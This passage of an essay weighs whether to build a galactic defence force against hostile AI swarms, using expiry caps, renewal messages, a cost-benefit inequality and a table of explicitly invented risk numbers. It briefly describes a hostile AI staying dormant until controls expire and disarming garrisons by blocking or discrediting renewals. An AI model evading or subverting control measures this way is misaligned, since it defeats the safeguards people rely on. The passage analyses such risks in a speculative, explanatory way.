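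An expiry date, such as a cap on the number of generations, would limit how long a dangerous containment force could last. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) bases this cap on telomeres, the ends of human chromosomes, which shorten each time a cell divides. But a seed of the hostile AI could stay dormant until the force had expired. Skeptic retells a story that Sagan used in 1994 to illustrate unintended consequences. The people of Camarina, an ancient Greek city in Sicily, drained a marsh to improve their health, and their enemies crossed the dry ground and wiped them out. A civilisation that retired its garrisons because nothing had happened for a million years might also be removing a defence it still needed.

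The garrisons could instead shut down if they went, say, 10,000 years without a valid renewal message from their government. This would disable abandoned garrisons, but a hostile AI could disarm a whole region without fighting by blocking or discrediting the renewals.

Most of these remedies make the force safer but also weaker. Confining it and capping its weapons seems to weaken it least, because the defenders' best chance is to stop a breakout while it is small and close to home.

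### When would it be worth building?

Let *S* be the chance that a swarm takes the Galaxy if nobody builds the force, and *e* the share of that risk the force would remove. Let *F* be the chance that the force causes an equally bad disaster, whether through a fault, a seizure or a war with its neighbours. Its cost to privacy and self-rule, *C*, is a fraction of everything at stake. The force is worth building only if

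$$eS > F + C.$$

The table uses invented numbers to compare two forces, leaving out *C* for the moment. The roving force can go anywhere and removes 99% of the risk from swarms, but has a 5% chance of causing a disaster of its own. Confined garrisons remove only 80% of that risk, but have a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster.

| Risk from swarms with no force | Total risk with confined garrisons | Total risk with a roving force | Safest choice |
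|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 5.0% | No force |
| 5% | 1.5% | 5.1% | Confined garrisons |
| 50% | 10.5% | 5.5% | Roving force |

On these numbers, confined garrisons are worth building once the risk from swarms exceeds about 0.6%. The roving force becomes the better choice only above about 24%. If the loss of freedom under the confined garrisons is as bad as losing 1% of everything at stake, their threshold rises from 0.6% to 1.9%.

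Nobody knows the values of *S* and *F*, and the people who would build the force may not be the best ones to estimate them. Sagan and Ostro noticed that nuclear asteroid defence appealed to parts of the American defence establishment when budgets were shrinking. They complained that a three-day workshop at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, had produced no clear statement that the technology might be dangerous. An organisation that wanted to run a galactic army would have a much stronger reason to exaggerate *S* and play down *F*.

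The value of *S* also depends on what else people do. If they learned to build trustworthy AI before settling other stars, and so cut the swarm risk from 5% to 0.5%, the danger from the confined garrisons in the table would outweigh their benefit.
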